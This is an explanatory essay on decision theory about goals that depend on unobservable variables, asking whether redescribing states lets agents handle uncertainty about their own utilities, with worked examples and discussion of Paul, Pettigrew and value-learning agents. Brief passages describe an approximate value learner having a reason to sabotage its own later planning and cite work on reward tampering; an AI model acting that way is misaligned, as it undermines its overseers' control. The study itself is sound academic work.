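# Utilities that depend on unobservable variables, and whether redescribing the states makes them accessible

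## What it means for a goal to depend on something unobserved

In decision theory, a goal depends on something unobserved when its success depends on a fact that the agent can at best infer. For example, a mother wants her son abroad to be happy, not just to sound happy on the telephone. A dying man wants a friend to keep a promise that nobody will be around to check. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent ranks actions by how good their possible results are and how probable each result is. This raises the question of how an agent can rank actions when it will never learn which result came about, or when it is unsure which results are good.

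One proposal is to describe the possible states of the world in more detail, so that each state also specifies the hidden variable and the correct utility function (the rule for scoring results). Uncertainty about the goal then becomes uncertainty about which state is actual, and the ordinary theory applies. Some critics reply that this only moves the difficulty into the probabilities the agent assigns to the new states. Others would define utility over what the agent observes, so that the goal no longer depends on anything hidden. Still others hold that someone must first specify what the hidden variable corresponds to in the world.

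### Acts, states and outcomes

Thoma's *Decision Theory* illustrates the layout of a decision problem with the choice between spending a year on a boat in the Caribbean and staying in one's home town. These are the acts. The states are the ways the world might be that matter to the choice and that the chooser does not control. Here, the boat is either seaworthy or not. Each act combined with each state yields an outcome, such as a year afloat with storm damage. This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published his theory in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, people in Savage's theory have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.

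A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the credence in each state times the utility of the outcome that the act yields there:

EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(outcome of A in S)

Thoma's would-be sailor has a credence of 0.5 that the boat is seaworthy. A year afloat has a utility of 200 without damage and 20 with damage, while life at home has a utility of 100 in either state. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should sail.

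Utilities have no natural zero or unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday ranks Cardiff highest and Amsterdam lowest, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

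Most decision theorists no longer use "utility" to mean a feeling. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain, in which case a person would presumably notice her own utility whenever she had any. Thoma objects that if rationality meant maximising one's own expected pleasure, nobody could rationally make someone else happy at her own expense. Present-day realists about utility mostly take it to measure the strength of a desire, while constructivists treat it as a convenient way of representing preferences. On either view, a person can get something she wants and feel nothing as a result.

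### What an agent observes and what it infers

An observation is anything that reaches the agent through its senses or instruments. An agent's history is the full sequence of its actions and observations, and it is all the evidence the agent has. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on a 2011 proposal by the researcher Daniel Dewey, starts this history at the agent's origin.

A latent variable is a quantity in the agent's model of the world that the agent infers from observations but never observes directly. Intelligence is a typical first example in statistics. Nobody can measure it directly, but people's rankings of one another by intelligence largely agree, and a model that includes it can account for patterns in what people do measure. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* extends the term to ordinary objects such as a ball, because the eye and the hand receive only colours and pressures,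 and the mind posits the ball to make sense of them. *Blueprints of the Mind*, a teaching page from the University of Basel, describes latent variables as "hidden causes" from which observations arise.

Used this broadly, the term covers nearly everything people care about. It also covers very different degrees of ignorance. Someone holding a ball has little doubt about its shape. But Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values are about, that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

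How far an observation bears on a latent variable depends on likelihoods. The likelihood of a piece of evidence, under some hypothesis, is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule, which Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, presents as the way rational agents update their beliefs about hypotheses in light of data, combines the likelihoods with the prior, the credence that the agent held before the evidence came in:

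new credence in h = (prior of h × likelihood under h) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

Suppose the sailor hires a surveyor who passes 80% of sound boats and 20% of unsound ones, and he passes hers. Her credence that the boat is seaworthy rises from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the surveyor instead passes every boat, a pass is equally likely whether the boat is sound or unsound, and her credence stays at 0.5.

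### Names on a spacecraft

The sailor will soon find out whether her boat leaks. Wentworth gives a contrasting example in a later review of his own essay. A sponsor pays a contractor to etch some names on a plaque that leaves the solar system on a spacecraft. The sponsor cares a good deal that the names are really there, but if someone left them off or removed the plaque at the last minute, the sponsor might never know.

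Wentworth came to this case from economics. While reading about incentives inside firms, he noticed that people can't assign credit or blame, or settle a bet, if they can't tell even in hindsight what happened. An agent can still calculate expected utility in that situation, because the formula above contains credences and utilities but no term for what the agent finds out afterwards. This can seem surprising because people usually think of utility as something they will know later. As Wentworth puts it, the inputs to a utility function are random variables in the agent's model, and the agent may never know their values.

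The sponsor's goal is therefore different from the goal of believing that the names are there. A good forged photograph would give the sponsor that belief without putting the names there. Wentworth makes the same distinction about happiness. He wants other people to be happy, including people he will never meet, and it isn't enough for them to look happy to him.

The sponsor now has to choose between two contractors. Contractor H etches the names with probability 0.9 and holds no ceremony. Contractor S etches them with probability 0.5 and holds a ceremony before the launch. The sponsor is also unsure whether the commission matters because the names travel to the stars or because of the public occasion. Each possibility corresponds to a utility hypothesis, written θ, which is a candidate for the correct utility function. Hypothesis θ1 assigns 10 if the names are etched and 0 otherwise. Hypothesis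 θ2 assigns 6 if there is a ceremony and 0 otherwise. The sponsor has credence p in θ1 and 1 − p in θ2.

If θ1 is correct, H is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and S is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If θ2 is correct, H is worth 0 and S is worth 6. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives:

H: 9p + 0(1 − p) = 9p

S: 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p

So H is the better choice when 9p > 6 − p, which means when p is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both contractors are worth 5.4. A sponsor who thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely should hire S, who is worth 5.5 compared with 4.5 for H, even though S leaves the names off half the time.

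The probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 depend on whom the sponsor hires, so the condition of the plaque, unlike the soundness of the boat, is partly within her control. Thoma describes two ways of handling this. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act, as the sums above do. Savage required states that do not depend on the act, such as "H would etch the names and S would not". Both methods give the same totals here.

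The example also stipulates that the 10 and the 6 lie on a common scale. Two people's preferences do not determine how the sizes of their utilities compare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same problem arises for two utility hypotheses. Doubling every number in θ2 would not change its ranking of any gambles, but S would then be worth 12 − 7p, and the threshold for hiring H would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

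### The four finer states

Before any redescription, the sponsor might list two states, one in which the names are on the plaque and one in which they are not. Redescription, also called fine-graining, splits each state according to which utility hypothesis is correct. If the plaque's condition is independent of which hypothesis is correct, the result is as follows.

| State | Probability if she hires H | Utility with H | Probability if she hires S | Utility with S |
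|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names there, θ1 correct | 0.9p | 10 | 0.5p | 10 |
| Names missing, θ1 correct | 0.1p | 0 | 0.5p | 0 |
| Names there, θ2 correct | 0.9(1 − p) | 0 | 0.5(1 − p) | 6 |
| Names missing, θ2 correct | 0.1(1 − p) | 0 | 0.5(1 − p) | 6 |

Multiplying and adding down the columns gives 9p and 6 − p again. The sponsor can now treat the problem as a single uncertainty about which of four states is actual.

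It is standard to mention the plaque in the states. Savage wanted the description of a state to include everything that might be relevant to the agent. Thoma reports a similar rule for outcomes from the philosopher James Joyce. On this rule, a description leaves out too much if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the outcome without it. "S does the job and holds a ceremony" breaks the rule for anyone who cares about the names.

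Mentioning the utility hypothesis in the outcome is less orthodox. Joyce's rule implies that the value of an outcome should not vary with the state in which it occurs, but in the table, a ceremony with no names on the plaque is worth 0 in one state and 6 in another. To keep the rule, one has to write the hypothesis into the outcome as well, so that "a ceremony, where ceremonies are what matters" and "a ceremony, where they are not" count as different outcomes. People disagree about whether these are two outcomes or one outcome under two valuations.

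### The fact and the utility hypothesis

The sponsor doesn't know whether the names are on the plaque or which utility hypothesis is correct, and resolving one uncertainty does not resolve the other. If she were certain of θ1, she would hire H, who would be worth 9 to her while S would be worth 5, but she would still never learn whether the names are on the plaque. If she were instead certain that H would etch the names and that S would not, H would be worth 10p to her and S would be worth 6 − 6p. Her choice would still depend on p, and she would prefer H only if p were above 0.375.

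Under the utility hypothesis θ2, the sponsor's history determines her utility, as it does for what Dewey calls an observation-utility agent, because she will see whether there is a ceremony. Under θ1, her utility depends on the plaque, and it can be 10 or 0 for the same history.

An engineer with a camera could check before the launch whether the names are there, but no comparable instrument comes to mind for the utility hypothesis. Uncertainty about it is still familiar, since philosophers have applied expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Dewey designed a type of agent, called a value learner, around the same kind of uncertainty. *Value learners & wireheading* describes the agent as having a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating that distribution on its history. To choose an action, the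 agent considers the possible future histories and weighs each one by how probable the action would make it and by the distribution over utility functions the agent would have if that history came about.

### What "accessible" can mean

Whether redescription makes a hidden goal accessible depends on the sense of the word, and at least three senses are in play.

In the weakest sense, a goal is *evaluable*: the agent can compute its expected utility. The sponsor's goal is evaluable, since she can work out that H is worth 9p. An agent often doesn't need to compute the full expected utility to make a decision. Wentworth imagines a total utility that is the sum of f(X₁), f(X₂) and so on, over a great many variables. If a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms. This is how someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without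 ever thinking about that stranger. Evaluation can still fail if the agent lacks a relevant concept. In another of Wentworth's examples, a premodern thinker might have no concept of genetic engineering. If asked to rank actions that involve it, he would have no probabilities from which to calculate their expected utility, even if he was clear about wanting healthy grandchildren.

A goal is *learnable* when some possible observation would change the agent's credence that it has been met. For example, the sponsor has hired S, who sends her a blurred photograph that seems to show lettering. If the probability of such a photograph is 0.8 when the names are there and 0.2 when they are not, her credence in the names rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as the sailor's did after the survey, so she has learned something without becoming certain. If S sends every client the same stock photograph, her credence does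 not change. Once the spacecraft has gone, if nobody kept records, every later observation may be equally uninformative, in which case her goal is still evaluable but no longer learnable. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give every observation the same probability whatever the agent does, and no evidence can then shift credence from one to the other.

A goal is *locatable* when someone can match its variable to something in the world, or to something in another model of the world. A plaque is easy to locate, but the happiness of ghosts, Wentworth's hard case, is not. Someone who cares about ghosts can have credences about their moods, revise those credences when the stairs creak, and calculate whether putting a candle in the window is worth the trouble. The goal is therefore both evaluable and learnable in her own model. But if there are no ghosts, a friend who wants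 to help her has nothing to make happy. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the general difficulty of saying which things in the world (if any) an agent's latent variables correspond to. A goal can also be locatable but not learnable. Wentworth mentions a person who went missing ten years ago. We know whose life it was, and it went well or badly, but those who hope it went well may never get any more evidence.

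These senses are harder to apply to the utility hypothesis than to the plaque. Given a value for p, evaluation is arithmetic. Learnability concerns whether any observation should raise or lower p. Locatability concerns whether "θ1 is correct" picks out a feature of the world, as "the names are there" does. Disputes over redescription depend largely on which of these senses is at issue, so a defender and a critic could both be right. A defender who calls the sponsor's goal accessible may mean only that the sponsor can compute 9p and 6 − p and act on the result. A critic who calls it inaccessible may mean that no evidence bears on p, or that p corresponds to nothing outside the sponsor's head.

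## The view that uncertainty about utility is ordinary uncertainty about the world

Defenders of redescription treat the sponsor's uncertainty about the plaque and her uncertainty about the correct utility hypothesis as the same kind of uncertainty about the world. On their view, someone who is unsure which utility hypothesis is correct is unsure which of several possible worlds she lives in, and expected utility theory already has a rule for that situation.

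### The construction

An ordinary decision problem has states w, acts a, and an outcome o(a, w) for each act in each state. Redescribing it takes four steps.

1. Replace each state w with the pairs (w, θ), one pair for every utility hypothesis θ under consideration.
2. Let the utility of act a in the state (w, θ) be θ(o(a, w)), which is the number that θ assigns to the outcome of a in w.
3. Assign a credence p(w, θ) to every pair, so that the credences add up to 1.
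4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(w, θ) · θ(o(a, w)), summed over all the pairs

Where the act affects the state, as hiring a contractor affects the plaque, p(w, θ | a) takes the place of p(w, θ).

The argument depends mainly on step 2. The sponsor is unsure whether θ1 or θ2 is correct, but she knows the combined rule, which gives a definite number in each of her four finer states. She therefore has a single utility function that she knows completely, and all her uncertainty is in p.

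The credence in step 3 has to cover the pairs jointly, because the fact and the utility hypothesis may be connected. Suppose the sponsor inherited the commission from an aunt and wants to carry out whatever mattered to her. If the aunt cared about the names, she probably left contractor S a careful list, which makes S more likely to etch them. Say S etches the names with probability 0.7 if θ1 is correct and 0.3 if θ2 is correct. If the sponsor thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, the overall chance that S etches the names is still 0.5, but S is now worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, up from 5.5 without the connection.

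If there is no such connection and the sponsor has to choose at once, her uncertainty about θ hardly matters. At p = 0.5 she makes the same choices as someone who is certain that the names are worth 5 and the ceremony 3. Her uncertainty matters more if she can learn something before choosing. Suppose the aunt's diary would settle which hypothesis is correct. If it favours the names, the sponsor hires H, who is worth 9. If it favours the ceremony, she hires S, who is worth 6. Her expected utility is 7.5 if she reads the diary first and 5.5 if she hires S without reading it, so the diary is worth up to 2 to her.

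She might instead pay an inspector who can tell her whether each contractor would etch the names. If the two contractors' performances are independent, the same method gives an expected utility of 6.4 with the inspector's report, so the report is worth 0.9. The sponsor should pay more to find out what matters than to find out what will happen to the plaque. She values the diary and the inspector's report by the same rule, which does not distinguish information about values from information about facts.

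Redescription is hard to object to in the story about the aunt, because which hypothesis is correct is a fact about her. The dispute is over people who are unsure about their own values and have nobody else's wishes to consult.

### Learning one's own tastes

By the 1970s, economists had a formal theory of people who are uncertain about their own utilities, called adaptive utility. In this theory, a person's utility function contains an unknown parameter, and she has a prior over its possible values. After an experience, she compares the utility she expected with the utility she got and revises her credences by Bayes' rule.

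A person who can learn her utilities from experience may have reason to try an option with a lower immediate expected utility. Suppose a diner at a canteen can order a familiar dish that is worth 5 to her, or a new one that she thinks has a 0.3 chance of being worth 8 to her and a 0.7 chance of being worth 2. The new dish has an expected utility of 3.8, so she should order the familiar one if she will eat there only once. If she will eat there for ten days, the familiar dish gives her a total of 50, while trying the new dish on the first day and then ordering whichever she prefers gives her an expected total of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × (2 + 45) = 56.9. Trying the new dish is better for any stay of three days or more. Such exploration is a form of investment that yields information, as Cyert and DeGroot observe in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), and the more a person invests early on,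 the sooner she can determine her utility function.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about one's own utilities need not be mysterious. The diner's palate is part of the world, just as the recipe is. But the diner learns what the dish is worth to her by eating it, whereas under θ1 the sponsor cannot learn what utility she got from anything she feels. Even the diner can learn this way only if her enjoyment is a reliable sign of her utility, which is safer to assume about a meal than about a promise to a dying man.

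Computer scientists arrived at the same sum when they wanted programs to choose on other people's behalf. A program that books travel for a client has to allow for the possibility that she cares more about price than about comfort. It can do so with a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. For each act, it calculates the expected utility under each function and then averages the results:

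EEU(a) = Σ p(θ) · [Σ p(w | a) · θ(o(a, w))]

The inner sum runs over the states and the outer sum over the hypotheses. The result is called "expected expected utility", and *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines when it leads to sensible decisions. When the hypothesis and the facts are independent, expected expected utility is the sum over pairs (w, θ) taken in a different order.

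A similar idea is well established in game theory. Boutilier notes that distributions over utility functions are central to games with incomplete information, in which the players do not know one another's payoffs. In the standard treatment, which goes back to John Harsanyi, each player has a "type" that includes the player's payoffs, and the others have credences about it. A bidder at an auction who wonders how much her rival wants the painting is uncertain about the world in the ordinary sense, but the rival knows how much he wants it. Redescription extends this treatment to cases in which nobody knows the utility function, including the person whose function it is.

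Boutilier also reports as a weakness that the decisions depend on how one represents each utility function, for instance on its scale, while ordinary expected-utility decisions do not. He uses the axioms of decision theory to find conditions under which the average makes sense, and concludes that these conditions matter for eliciting people's preferences in general.

### Paul's challenge and Pettigrew's answer

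The diner can taste the new dish and go back to the old one. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that offer no such trial. Paul argues that some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way. No one can learn what it is like to eat durian, a notoriously smelly fruit, from a description. Having a first child is a much weightier example, and it may also change what the parent cares about.

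A woman is deciding whether to have a child, largely on the basis of what it would be like for her. To maximise expected utility, she has to assign a value to being a parent. That value depends on what parenthood would be like for her, which she can't know until she is a parent. Paul concludes that she can't assign the value and so has no expected utility to maximise. The would-be sailor knew how good a year afloat would be and lacked only information about the boat, whereas the would-be parent may have excellent information about pregnancy, money and sleep and still lack one of the utilities.

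Richard Pettigrew's answer, in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), is to fine-grain the states. The woman doesn't know how much she would value parenthood, but she can have credences about how much she would value it, and other people's experience can inform them. Suppose that a life without children is worth 5 to her, and that she has credence q that being a parent would be worth 12 to her and credence 1 − q that it would be worth 2. Having a child then has an expected utility of

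12q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 10q

which is more than 5 when q is above 0.3. If what she hears from parents who resemble her leaves her with a credence of 0.4, she should have the child, at an expected utility of 6. If further testimony lowers her credence to 0.25, the figure falls to 4.5 and she should not.

This defeats the argument as Paul first puts it. The woman can consider the hypothesis that parenthood would be worth 12 to her without imagining parenthood from the inside, and she can have evidence for it without having been a parent. Similarly, someone who has never eaten durian can learn that most people with her tastes dislike it, and decline it on that basis. So Paul has shown that imagination cannot supply some utilities, but it doesn't follow that the woman has no expected utility.

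Paul replied that such a choice would not be authentically the woman's own. People ordinarily make a decision like this by looking ahead to the lives they might lead and asking which one they want. Pettigrew's method replaces this with reports about other people. If a woman has never wanted children, but studies suggest that women like her are usually glad to have had them, it would be odd for her to have a child because of the studies.

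A defender of Pettigrew can say that the would-be parent's lack of desire for children is itself evidence about how much she would value having them, so a sensible credence would take it into account. The defender can add that she is estimating her own utility, even when the evidence comes from strangers, just as a patient who chooses a treatment because of how earlier patients fared has not usually let them choose for her. The analogy with medicine is imperfect, though, because the patient knows what recovery is worth to her and uses the statistics to find out how likely it is, while the would-be parent uses them to find out how much she would value having children.

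Authenticity is therefore a reason to doubt that the woman should decide in this way, but not that she can calculate the result. Paul's reply sets a further standard for good choices, and whether a choice can be rational without meeting it depends on what one means by "rational".

Fine-graining works less well for the other kind of experience Paul discusses, the kind that changes what a person cares about. The pairs (w, θ) suit an agent who doesn't know which utility function is correct. But the woman may know that she values her independence above everything now and would value her child above everything afterwards, in which case she is uncertain about neither utility function. One can write down a hypothesis on which her present values count and another on which her later values count, but it is unclear what fact her credences in them would track. Pettigrew later treated this problem separately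 in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he gives weights to the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. These weights express how much each self's values should count, not how probable it is that each self is right.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's value learner puts the construction to work for an artificial agent that starts out ignorant of its goal. The designers specify in advance what counts as evidence about the correct utility function. Suppose that the agent has the history h so far and is considering an action a. Let h′ stand for any complete history, up to some final time, that begins with h and a. The value of a is then

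V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · [Σ P(θ | h′) · θ(h′)]

where the outer sum runs over the complete histories and the inner one over the utility hypotheses. Multiplying the probability of a history, given the action, by the credence in θ at the end of it gives a joint credence in the pair (h′, θ), so the formula is the sum over pairs again, with complete histories in place of states.

The agent uses the credences it would have at the end of the history, not its current ones, and the difference matters. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. One utility hypothesis scores delivery to the home, and the other delivery to the workplace. The drone considers the two equally likely, and it can find out where the customer is for a small penalty.

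Suppose a correct delivery has a utility of 1 and finding out which hypothesis is correct lowers utility by 0.1. If the drone simply picks a destination, its expected utility is 0.5. If it finds out first, it will be certain of the correct hypothesis by the time it delivers, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But if it evaluated that plan using its present fifty-fifty mixture of the hypotheses, a delivery to either address would score 0.5 whatever the drone had discovered. Finding out would then seem to lower its expected utility to 0.4, so the drone would never do it.

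The essay acknowledges that value learning is a roundabout way to deliver a sandwich. A designer could give the drone the fixed goal of getting the sandwich to the customer and treat the customer's location as an ordinary unknown. This supports redescription, because both designs lead to the same behaviour and the designer can include the location in either w or θ. But the example does not show that every uncertainty about value can be redescribed this way, because the drone's two utility hypotheses depended on an ordinary fact about where the customer was.

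Dewey's hypotheses also score histories, so θ1, which scores the plaque, does not fit his formula. A designer could replace θ1 with 10 times the probability of the names given the history. If that probability comes from the same credences as the rest of the calculation, every plan keeps the expected utility it had under θ1.

The inner sum in the formula depends only on the complete history. Once the designers have fixed the hypotheses and the rule for updating credences about them, the whole sum is a single utility function over histories. The essay presents this as a limitation for anyone who wants to understand how an agent's values could change. A defender of redescription should expect this result, since the sponsor's combined rule was also a single fixed function.

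The essay also objects, more practically, that the exact calculation is infeasible and that approximations to it go wrong. An agent that looks only N steps ahead will want its successor at the next step to look N − 1 steps ahead, the one after that N − 2, and so on, so that all of them aim at the same final moment. It therefore has a reason to sabotage its own later planning. This is a serious obstacle to building a value learner, but it does not bear on whether uncertainty about utility is uncertainty about the world.

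### The value of reflecting on one's values

The sponsor could read a diary and the drone could look up an address, but many people who are unsure of their values just think harder. It is not obvious that decision theory can be used to determine when this is worthwhile. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart for becoming clearer about one's own values.

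In their model, an agent reflects by splitting an act into more specific versions that she had not considered. They use a version of Jeffrey's theory in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, so any act can in principle be split further. The agent doesn't yet know what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will assign to the two versions, but she has a probability distribution over them.

The theorem has two main conditions. One is that her present valuation of the act equals what she expects to think of it after reflection:

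U(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂]

Here q is the probability she will then give to the first version, supposing that she does A. The principle is reasonable, because someone who expects reflection to lower her opinion of a job should lower it already. The other condition, which London and Mohseni call refinement uncertainty, is that the agent's distribution must be spread out smoothly, so that there is zero probability that u₁ and u₂ are exactly equal. They also assume that the act of reflecting does not lower her utility and that deciding to reflect is not itself evidence about anything.

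Under these conditions, refining an act that is currently best strictly raises the agent's expected utility. Before reflecting, the agent has to accept a weighted average of the act's two versions, but afterwards she can pick the better one. The better version is always at least as good as the average, and it is strictly better unless the two versions are equally good.

Suppose the sponsor is about to hire S, who is worth 5.5 to her, and has never considered where to hold the ceremony. She expects to find on reflection that one venue would raise that value to 7 and the other would lower it to 4, though she can't yet say which venue is better. The average is still 5.5, but after reflecting she can choose the better venue and get 7. London and Mohseni show that if each round of reflection lowers her utility by a fixed amount and has a smaller expected gain than the one before, she should continue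 until the next round's expected gain falls below that amount.

The theorem concerns a different kind of splitting from the construction. The sponsor gains in the theorem because she can choose between the venues, but she can't choose whether θ1 or θ2 is correct. If she splits hiring S into those two cases, S is worth the same as before, and she gains only if she has some evidence, such as the diary, that shows which case she is in. So the theorem gives her a reason to think about what a ceremony is for, but not a way to find out whether ceremonies matter.

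London and Mohseni deny that refining one's values is just another way of learning facts, but their mathematics fits the view that it is. They treat the utilities an agent will arrive at as random quantities with a joint probability distribution, much as one would treat the results of a boat survey.

They argue for the denial using games. Information can hurt a player whose opponent reacts to it, so Good's guarantee does not hold in games. They argue that refinement is beneficial even there. In their leading example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first each thinks that any gain for one of them is a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker realises that he wants the rind for his pastries. They can now divide the orange so that both do better than they expected.

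Suppose the arborist places 0.9 of the orange's value in the fruit and 0.1 in the rind, and the baker does the reverse. If they cut the orange in half, each gets 0.5. If the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, each gets 0.9. London and Mohseni find that in bargaining of this kind, the gains grow as the parties' priorities diverge.

They go beyond the orange example to claim that, in games where one player's gain is initially the other's loss, both players can expect to gain at the best available equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would want to depart alone) when one player refines an act. The argument is sound for the player who refines but looks doubtful for the opponent. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose player 1 splits "show heads" into two versions, and in the version player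 1 prefers, player 2's payoffs change by small amounts, x if player 2 shows heads and y if player 2 shows tails. The refined game has only one equilibrium, where player 2's payoff is (x + y) ÷ (4 + y − x). If x and y are independent and follow the same distribution, symmetrical around zero, the average of this payoff is exactly zero.

The bargaining theorem has a similar gap. Its proof assumes that a wider range of possible deals never leaves either party worse off under Nash's solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains. A wider range cannot reduce that product, but it is known to reduce one party's gain in some cases.

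Even if both theorems held in full, they would be weak evidence that learning about values is a special kind of learning. The arborist gains because she has a new option, to take the fruit and leave the rind. New options affect games differently from new information, whether or not values are involved. Her discovery can also naturally be described as factual, since she noticed that the seeds are the part that grows into trees. London and Mohseni set Paul's cases aside on the ground that the agents in those cases are making the values they already endorse more precise.

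### Credences and a common scale

The construction lets an agent evaluate acts by a hidden goal in a fairly general range of cases. Given a list of utility hypotheses, a joint credence over the pairs and a common scale, every act has an expected utility. The agent never needs to find out which hypothesis was correct, just as she never needs to find out about the plaque. She can treat the utility that Paul thought was missing as one more thing to have credences about.

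The construction supplies neither the credences nor the scale. The scale affects the answer, since doubling every number in θ2 moved the threshold for hiring H. Occasionally an agent needs neither credences nor a scale. If a third contractor would etch the names with probability 0.95 and also hold a ceremony, that contractor is worth 9.5 under θ1 and 6 under θ2. No other contractor does better under either hypothesis, so the sponsor can hire this one whatever p is and whatever the relative scale of the hypotheses. London and Mohseni prove that when two values conflict and the agent thinks such an option is possible, the agent has some chance of finding one by reflecting, though it may not.

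In other cases the sponsor needs a value for p. A defender of redescription can fairly answer that the sailor needed one too. She could not learn from expected utility theory that the boat had an even chance of being seaworthy, but seaworthiness is still a fact about boats. The comparison is convincing when something in the world settles which hypothesis is correct, as the aunt's wishes, the diner's palate and the customer's address did. It is less convincing when the sponsor is acting for herself, has thought the matter over, and still can't say whether the names are what count.

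## The view that redescription moves the difficulty into the agent's credences

Critics of redescription can start from the sponsor who is acting for herself and can't say whether the names are what count. They accept that once she has a credence p in θ1, she can work out which contractor to hire. But they object that she has only replaced her uncertainty about what to value with uncertainty about what p should be. If no evidence bears on p, then setting it decides what a choice of values would have decided, and calling it a credence makes it no easier to find.

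### Why some odds never change

The complaint rests on a short proof. For any evidence e, Bayes' rule gives the new credence in each hypothesis:

P(θ1 | e) = P(θ1) · P(e | θ1) ÷ P(e)

P(θ2 | e) = P(θ2) · P(e | θ2) ÷ P(e)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(e):

P(θ1 | e) ÷ P(θ2 | e) = [P(e | θ1) ÷ P(e | θ2)] × [P(θ1) ÷ P(θ2)]

The new odds are the likelihood ratio times the old odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this the ratio form of Bayes' theorem and points out that evidence affects the comparison only through the likelihood ratio. If θ1 and θ2 are observationally equivalent, P(e | θ1) equals P(e | θ2), so the ratio is 1 and the new odds equal the old odds. The proof holds whether e is a single observation or a whole lifetime's history, including the results of any experiments the agent thought of trying.

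The odds stay fixed, but the credences may change. Suppose the sponsor has credence 0.3 in θ1, 0.2 in θ2 and 0.5 in a third hypothesis, and evidence then rules out the third. Her credences in the first two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, but θ1 is still one and a half times as probable as θ2.

Take two sponsors with the same commission. The first has credence 0.5 in θ1, so S is worth 5.5 to her and H 4.5, and she hires S. The second has credence 0.7, so H is worth 6.3 to her and S 5.3, and she hires H. Suppose that these are the only two hypotheses, and that nothing either sponsor could see or feel is more probable under one than under the other. Then their credences will stay at 0.5 and 0.7 even if they pool everything they know, however long they talk. A good photograph could bring them to agree about the lettering on the plaque, but it would not change their credences in θ1, because the lettering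 has no bearing on which hypothesis is correct.

Two people buying a boat can learn from observations in a way the two sponsors cannot. If the buyers start with credences of 0.5 and 0.7 and consult five surveyors of the kind the sailor hired, whose mistakes are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and five passes raise both credences above 0.999. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy measures the information in an observation by the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a pass carries 2 bits, while every observation available to the sponsors carries none.

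Giving a range for p instead of an exact value does not help either. Suppose a third sponsor says only that p is between 0.5 and 0.7. A vague prior tends to narrow as evidence comes in if the evidence can separate the hypotheses. Here it cannot, so her range will stay the same, and it includes 0.6, the threshold for hiring H.

A prior that nothing can shift behaves like a fixed set of values. The article *fully updated deference*, which is about artificial agents that are unsure of their own goals, makes this point about uncertainty that no possible observation can resolve. The agent averages over the uncertainty and acts as if it had one constant utility function. The second sponsor, for instance, acts like someone who is certain that the names are worth 7 and the ceremony 1.8. Dewey's value learner likewise reduces to a single utility function over histories, and *Pitfalls of learning a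 reward function online* (2020) contains the same result for agents that learn a reward function, the rule that scores their results. If no history changes the credences, the prior fixes each candidate's weight before the agent acts.

### The likelihood that nobody can learn

A defender can deny that θ1 and θ2 are observationally equivalent by pointing to apparent evidence about the correct utility function, such as the sponsor's feelings about the plaque, her friends' advice, or the instructions and corrections people give to the artificial agents they build. But these count as evidence only if some likelihood connects them to the hypotheses, and the critic can ask where that likelihood comes from.

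Anyone who doubts the surveyor's pass rates can look up the boats he has passed and see how many sank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an HIV test that comes out positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A laboratory can establish such rates by testing patients whose condition it has determined by a better method. In both examples, the likelihood comes from cases where somebody found out the truth.

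Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an artificial agent for which there are no such cases. The agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area on a small grid of rocks and diamonds, but its installed reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent visits them. In one design, which they call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden variable and the user's corrections as data about it. To use the data, the agent needs a prior over possible intended reward functions and a likelihood, which is the probability of each correction given the intended reward function, the current state and the agent's action.

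The agent can learn what corrections the user makes, but it never observes the intended reward, so it has no record of which corrections went with which intentions. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the likelihood "cannot be learned from data within the model", and the designer has to specify it. They add that the agent's conclusions are highly sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood.

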